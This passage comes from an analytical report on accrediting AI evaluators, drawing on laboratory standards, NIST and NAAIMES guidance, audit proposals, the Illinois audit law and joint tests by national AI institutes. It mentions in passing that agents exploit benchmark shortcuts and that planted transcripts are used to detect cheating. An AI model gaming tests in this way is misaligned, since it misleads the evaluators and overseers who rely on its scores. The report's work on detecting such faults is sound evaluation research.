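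The benefit of accreditation was clearest for new tests. When laboratories began testing for *NRAS* variants in 2013, accredited ones made about half as many errors as the others in the first two years. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers included the next two years, perhaps because the other laboratories had gained experience. Experience also mattered in *KRAS* testing, where errors fell by 28% with each step up in the number of samples a laboratory tested per year, such as from 10–99 to 100–249.

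Tack and colleagues conclude that accreditation is needed to ensure high quality, but an observational study can't establish this because careful laboratories may be more likely to seek accreditation. How long a laboratory had been accredited also had no detectable effect on its *KRAS* and *NRAS* results.

Other studies point in the same direction but have similar weaknesses. *Causes behind error rates for predictive biomarker testing* reports that accredited laboratories were less likely to have incorrect results in such schemes. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites lower error rates in blood-group testing at laboratories with either accreditation or a certified management system, but doesn't separate the two. In a Tanzanian hospital laboratory, *Implementation of the laboratory quality management system (ISO 15189)* records large improvements after staff adopted the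 equivalent standard for medical laboratories, including a rise in the parasitology section's score on outside tests from 45% to 100%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the standard's effect from that of other changes.

*Impact of ISO/IEC 17025 laboratory accreditation in sub-Saharan Africa* measured compliance rather than errors. It found that one medicines-testing laboratory did better in audits after accreditation. However, a laboratory can follow its procedures more closely without getting more accurate results. Together, the studies make a modest benefit from accreditation plausible, especially when a laboratory introduces a difficult new test.

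### What accreditation doesn't cover

Accreditation covers specific tests at specific locations, and assessors can examine only part of a laboratory's work. The certificate for Synlab's drug-driving tests remained valid after an assessment that did not examine them. A customer therefore needs to check that the laboratory's accreditation covers the test, and may also want to know when assessors last examined that test.

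Most corrections are also private. Clause 4.2 generally requires laboratories to keep customers' information confidential unless the customer agrees to its release or the law requires it. In the lead example, the laboratory tells the school, but under the standard, parents would find out only if the school told them. The Synlab withdrawals became public because the results had been used in criminal cases. An AI evaluator that publishes its scores can't identify many of the people who use them, so it needs to publish corrections to reach them.

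A competent laboratory can also carry out a test that doesn't answer the customer's question. An accurate blood test shows whether a driver was over the legal limit for THC, but not how badly the drug affected their driving. The standard requires a laboratory to validate its own methods for their intended use and to tell a customer if a requested method seems inappropriate, but these rules only help if someone notices the mismatch. This seriously limits what accreditation could do for AI evaluation. A laboratory could run τ-bench exactly as specified, record every setting and get the same scores as its peers, and an agent that does nothing would still pass 38% of the airline tasks.

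## Proposals to accredit or set standards for AI evaluators

Governments, researchers and auditing firms have proposed rules for testing AI systems, some modelled on older kinds of testing and auditing. Most of the rules are voluntary, and the mandatory ones apply only to developers or city agencies. An independent evaluator that publishes a wrong score and doesn't correct it breaks none of the rules described here.

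### Voluntary guidance

On January 30, 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of its guidance on automated benchmark tests, mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until March 31, and an international guide published in July still linked to the draft.

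In their comments, researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective, because accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable an agent is. If one agent always solves the same half of its tasks and another has an even chance on every task, both average 50%. But if they attempt each task four times, the first succeeds on all four attempts for 50% of the tasks, and the second for about 6%.

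NIST's AI 800-3, from February 2026, is about statistics. It separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. The two have different margins of error. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 questions four times each. As in the earlier example on repeated questions, W (the variance between runs of the same question) is 0.08 and B (the variance between questions) is 0.12. The standard errors are:

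- on these 100 questions: √(W/4 ÷ 100) = √(0.02 ÷ 100), or about 1.4 percentage points
- on all such questions: √((W/4 + B) ÷ 100) = √(0.14 ÷ 100), or about 3.7 percentage points

According to a summary by Future Ethics, NIST found that evaluators often calculate confidence intervals with methods that don't match what they are estimating. An evaluator that reports too narrow an interval beside a claim about general mathematical ability makes the claim look far more precise than it is.

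NIST recommends a type of statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. NIST tested this approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But like Koyejo and Truong's search for faulty questions, the approach can't distinguish a wrong answer key from a very hard question when every AI model fails.

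NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the international guide that linked to NIST's draft. NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The guide, written for outside evaluators that run existing tests, advises them to keep full logs, record the exact model, provider and code revision, and number each version of a test. It also advises them to begin with small runs, read transcripts, and compare a language-model grader's verdicts with people's. It recommends that evaluators who find a fault document it, decide whether to repeat the affected runs, and record what they did.

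An evaluator that followed this advice would avoid many of the faults in the earlier cases. But the guide does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of the advice on agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will work on agents next.

NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's items to tune the prompts and settings, and only the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. On τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the split would leave 10 to 15 for the reported score. With 15 tasks and a true score of 60%, a single run would have a standard error of about 13 points. With a benchmark this small, an evaluator would do better to tune on separate tasks, as METR does.

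NAAIMES also recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores, to catch a model that a hosting company is running badly. An evaluator should look just as hard for faults when its own score is higher than the developer's.

### Auditing developers, and auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine a developer's safety and security as a whole, using confidential information, instead of testing one model at a time. They define four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable AI systems. At level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

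The proposal would also create an accreditation programme to certify auditors in tiers and by speciality. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, would supervise them. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Under one proposal, auditors would have to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if a key assumption stopped holding. This would help when a developer updates a model after a test. It would not have helped with METR's statistical mistake, because the estimates were wrong from the start and needed a correction, and no later change would have made them lapse.

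The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know the work well, but some of their employers could gain from a larger market for audits. Not every co-author endorses every part of the proposal.

### Public rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers that choose to sign it. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is correct for the conditions of the test. The do-nothing agent cast doubt on the internal validity of τ-bench. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test. Reproducibility was the problem with o3-mini's two FrontierMath scores.

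The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires some AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Skadden, notes that similar laws in California and New York don't require an independent audit.

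The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require on-site review and restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. METR has negotiated with Anthropic the right to tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but the audit provisions don't give the auditor that right.

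The audit covers whether the developer complied with the law's requirements, including the safety framework it has to write and follow, but doesn't directly cover whether the developer's test results are right. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability with a token limit that is far too low, and honestly publishes the low score. An auditor could find full compliance unless the framework required a better test. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't specify which ones apply to AI.

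New York State has a bill on outside verification that developers comply with transparency and safety requirements. The bill was introduced and referred to a Senate committee on May 15, 2026, and FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no later action.

New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) describes three bills, known together as the GUARD Act, that govern the city's own use of AI. They create an office to audit the AI tools that city agencies use, set mandatory standards for testing and independent evaluation, and require a public list of the systems the office has assessed before use. Residents could learn from the list that a system had been assessed, but not whether the assessment was wrong.

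| Proposal | Who has to follow it | What it calls for | Public correction of a wrong finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 and 800-3 | Nobody | Sound benchmark tests and statistics | No duty |
| NAAIMES guide | Nobody | Logs, version numbers, trial runs, transcript review | No duty |
| Frontier AI auditing | Nobody yet | Audits at four levels by accredited auditors | Findings lapse if key assumptions fail |
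| EU code, evaluation appendix | Developers that sign | Internal and external validity, reproducibility | Not one of the three requirements |
| Illinois law | Large developers | Yearly independent audit of compliance | No duty in the audit provisions |

Two other provisions of the Illinois law come closest to a duty to correct. The first bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks. A developer that kept a summary online after learning it was wrong might break this rule, although the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The second requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If they learn more afterwards, they "may" file an amended report, but they don't have to. ISO/IEC 17025 is stricter and can require accredited laboratories to tell customers about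 errors.

### Joint tests by national institutes

National AI institutes have run several exercises that resemble the proficiency tests that laboratories take. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores they each obtained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

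| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read transcripts together, and traced the gap to token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points. Singapore's institute published both the old and new scores with an explanation, which is more than many of the benchmark maintainers in the earlier cases did.

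The SQuAD2.0 gap came from deliberate differences in method. The US institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. All three scores may be correct for the methods used, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge another institute's score by more than nine points.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a larger exercise in July 2025 that tested agents. Evaluators from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open models on the hacking benchmarks Cybench and InterCode. They agreed on baseline settings of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but each then varied different settings, so the exercise measured the effect of the settings rather than how closely their results matched. The models encountered faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed.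 In another part of the exercise, two language models judged whether agents had behaved safely, and disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time.

The two published accounts of this exercise contradict each other. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, that raising the temperature hurt Model E's performance and had little effect on Model F's. UK AISI's summary reports the reverse. The labels are probably swapped in the summary, because the full report gives detailed results for Model E, whose average InterCode score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The mistake does little harm because both models are anonymous, but somebody comparing the two documents would have caught it.

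The closest thing to a proficiency test for agents came in June 2026. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe how the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested three models on 12 office and customer-service scenarios. In one, an agent passes work files to new employees and has to leave out passwords. The institutes agreed on the scenarios and scoring criteria, and used the same language model as the judge, but each built its own software. These are the results for the six scenarios that Singapore designed, with 60 runs per model at each institute:

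| Model | Fully correct: Singapore | Fully correct: Korea | Fully correct and safe: Singapore | Fully correct and safe: Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

Models A and C each performed about the same in both set-ups. Model B scored 23 points lower in Korea's set-up, going from the most often correct of the three to the least. If the 60 runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. But the runs came from only six scenarios, so the evidence is weaker than that. When a run had to be safe as well as correct, Model B still came first at both institutes.

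Scoring rules explain part of another difference. On the Korean-designed scenarios, Model C was fully correct in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50% of Korea's. Singapore excluded eight runs that reached its step limit, while no run reached Korea's limit. Counting those eight as failures lowers Singapore's figure to 56.7%, which removes more than half of the gap.

The two teams had designed the scenarios together and shared their scoring criteria, but their results still differed, which shows how hard the EU's reproducibility requirement would be to meet. Baek and colleagues intended some of the differences between the set-ups, so the different results don't show that either institute made a mistake.

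### How the laboratory requirements would fit

Some laboratory requirements would suit AI evaluators with little change, but others assume things that evaluators don't have.

| Laboratory requirement | Fit with AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Impartiality | Good. An evaluator can examine its funding and contracts as a laboratory does |
| Validation of methods | Partial. Tasks, harnesses and models change within months |
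| Measurement uncertainty | Good for chance variation, poor for faults such as wrong answer keys |
| Monitoring with known samples | Poor for a whole test, because no model has a known true score |
| Comparison with other laboratories | Possible if everyone can run exactly the same model |
| Nonconforming work | Good. It mainly requires records and a named person to decide |
| Amended reports | Partial. A laboratory tells its customer, but an evaluator's readers are mostly unknown |
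| Inspection by assessors | Partial. Many tasks and models are secret |

METR replaced its first set of time-horizon tasks after about ten months, so an accreditor might have approved that version just as METR stopped using it. An alternative is to accredit the evaluator's process. Whatever a benchmark measures, an assessor would check that the evaluator runs a do-nothing agent on it, has a second person review the analysis code, and records faults.

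The auditing firm BABL AI argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that ISAE 3000, an existing standard for audits outside ordinary financial accounts, provides the structure needed for AI assurance. The standard distinguishes between the party responsible for a system, the party that measures it and the practitioner who gives assurance. For an AI model, these could be the developer, an evaluator such as METR and a separate auditor. BABL AI would gain from this arrangement, but separating the roles is still useful.

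τ-bench's developers had documented a manual review, but the benchmark still contained wrong answer keys. An accreditor that checked only the process would have missed them. An accreditation scheme would therefore need to test how well an evaluator finds errors, as well as whether it looks for them.

Evaluators can keep their tasks secret and still be assessed, because an assessor can read the tasks on the evaluator's premises without taking copies, as the Illinois law may require auditors to do. Epoch AI would need OpenAI's permission to show an assessor the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned, so evaluators should negotiate the right to show tasks to assessors when they sign a contract. Confidential inspection can confirm that an answer key is sound, but the public has to trust the inspector.

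Evaluators can publish a lot about their tests without revealing sensitive details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to explain what each test is for and what kind of user it represents. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible, except for details such as weapons-related questions or methods for defeating safeguards. Corrections rarely require disclosing such details. For example, an evaluator can report that 12 answer keys were wrong and that correcting them raised scores by four points, without publishing any questions.

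NIST has also begun testing models on data that developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will start with large models that handle both images and text. As with FrontierMath, keeping the data secret will leave the evaluator to find most of the errors itself.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

The missing true score matters less if the organizer divides a proficiency test into parts. A laboratory can receive water with a known amount of lead, and an AI evaluator can receive prepared materials with known faults. Several evaluators could take a test like this one:

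| Part | What each evaluator receives | Correct result known? | Faults it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed run | The same open-weight model, 200 tasks and a settings file | No | Environment, harness or grader |
| Free run | The same model and tasks, with a free choice of harness | No | Poor elicitation |
| Transcripts | 100 prepared transcripts, some with planted faults | Yes | Missed cheating or broken tasks |
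| Analysis | Simulated passes and failures from a known curve | Yes | Mistakes in the statistics |

For the first two parts, the organizer would supply the model as a file and specify the software that runs it, because hosting companies can change a model or ignore its settings. A model in a fixed file also can't learn the answers after the organizer writes the tasks. The organizer would have to block internet access. It would also have to replace the model periodically, because an old one may be too weak to find the shortcuts that newer models exploit.

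Evaluators that run the same tasks should get similar scores in the fixed run. If W is 0.08 and each of the 200 tasks is run five times, each score has a standard error from chance of √(0.08 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.9 points. The organizer could therefore calculate z-scores as laboratories do, with σ set at 1 point.

The choice of assigned value matters when there are few participants. Suppose the 2024 pilot had used a σ of 1 on its first GSM8K scores, taking the British and American scores as published. With the average, 93.7, as the assigned value, Singapore would get a z-score of −3.8 and the US +2.7. The US would get a warning because Singapore's low score had pulled down the average. With the median, 94.8, Singapore would get −4.9 and the US +1.6, so only Singapore would have to look for a fault. The median would fail too if most participants shared a fault, for example because they all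 used the same testing software.

The free run needs a different standard. The same calculation on the SQuAD2.0 results gives Britain −4.2 and the US +5.2, although nobody made a mistake. For a free run, the organizer should publish the settings with the scores and ask low scorers whether a better harness would change their conclusions.

I would give the most weight to the last two parts, because they test for errors that can go unnoticed when evaluators agree. The third part is practical, since Mohl and colleagues have already planted faults in transcripts to develop their scanners. The fourth would have exposed the penalty in METR's analysis code, which two evaluators using the same code would both have missed. Neither part requires running a model. The fixed run would also be fairly cheap, since Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of less than $2 per run for their leaderboard. At that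 price, 1,000 runs would cost each evaluator about $1,800.

### Arguments for and against accreditation

Much of the case for accreditation comes from people who sell AI assurance. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, says he would build accreditation first because clients have "no way of telling externally whether a company is equipped" to do evaluations. Clients choose from a handful of familiar evaluators, which makes it hard for a good newcomer to get work.

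Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that a client's payments will always make an evaluator look less impartial, so someone outside the relationship has to check. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, wants standards that specify what an evaluation should achieve without prescribing the exact test. Both could benefit commercially from accreditation. Their argument about clients is still strong, because even expert readers in the earlier cases often couldn't tell a sound score from a faulty one.

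One objection to accreditation is that small evaluators might struggle to afford it. A large testing company can spread the cost of assessments and paperwork over many clients, but a small non-profit might have to give up some of its testing, even if it is better at finding faults. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* doesn't oppose accreditation, but it calls philanthropic funding for independent assessors unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a shared fund. Such a fund could also pay for accreditation, provided that the companies had no say in which evaluators received the money.

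Accreditation could also protect established firms from competition. Fathom warns that the largest incumbents may define the field if the people who do assurance work don't organize. Those incumbents could do the same through an accreditation scheme if they wrote its requirements. Many of the errors in the earlier cases came to light through people no such scheme would have covered, such as a GitHub user, a blogger and academics with no contract. Laws that accept only accredited evaluators' findings should still let such outsiders challenge a result.

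The most serious objection is that standards or accreditation could give false assurance. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) warned that standards alone would be insufficient and could do harm, and proposed an EU taskforce that could keep adapting them. Brundage and colleagues, who favour accreditation, also worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the technology. Even in drug testing, where methods are far more settled, accreditation probably made police and prosecutors less likely to question Synlab's unreliable results.

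The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for leading developers, takes a middle position. It wants good practice to develop alongside longer-term standards. Waiting for practice to settle avoids standardizing poor methods, but developers also have an interest in delaying binding rules. Evaluators don't need settled methods to keep a public log of corrections, name the person who handles complaints, or tell users when a result is in doubt. A government that relies on an evaluator's results could require these practices by contract now, and add proficiency tests once several evaluators have tried them.

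Liability could discourage evaluators from admitting mistakes. Fathom notes that nobody has settled who is responsible if a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. Chowdhury wants legal protection for independent evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues propose protecting good-faith auditors who follow established practice. Lawmakers could make prompt public correction a condition of that protection, so an evaluator would risk more by hiding an error than by disclosing it.
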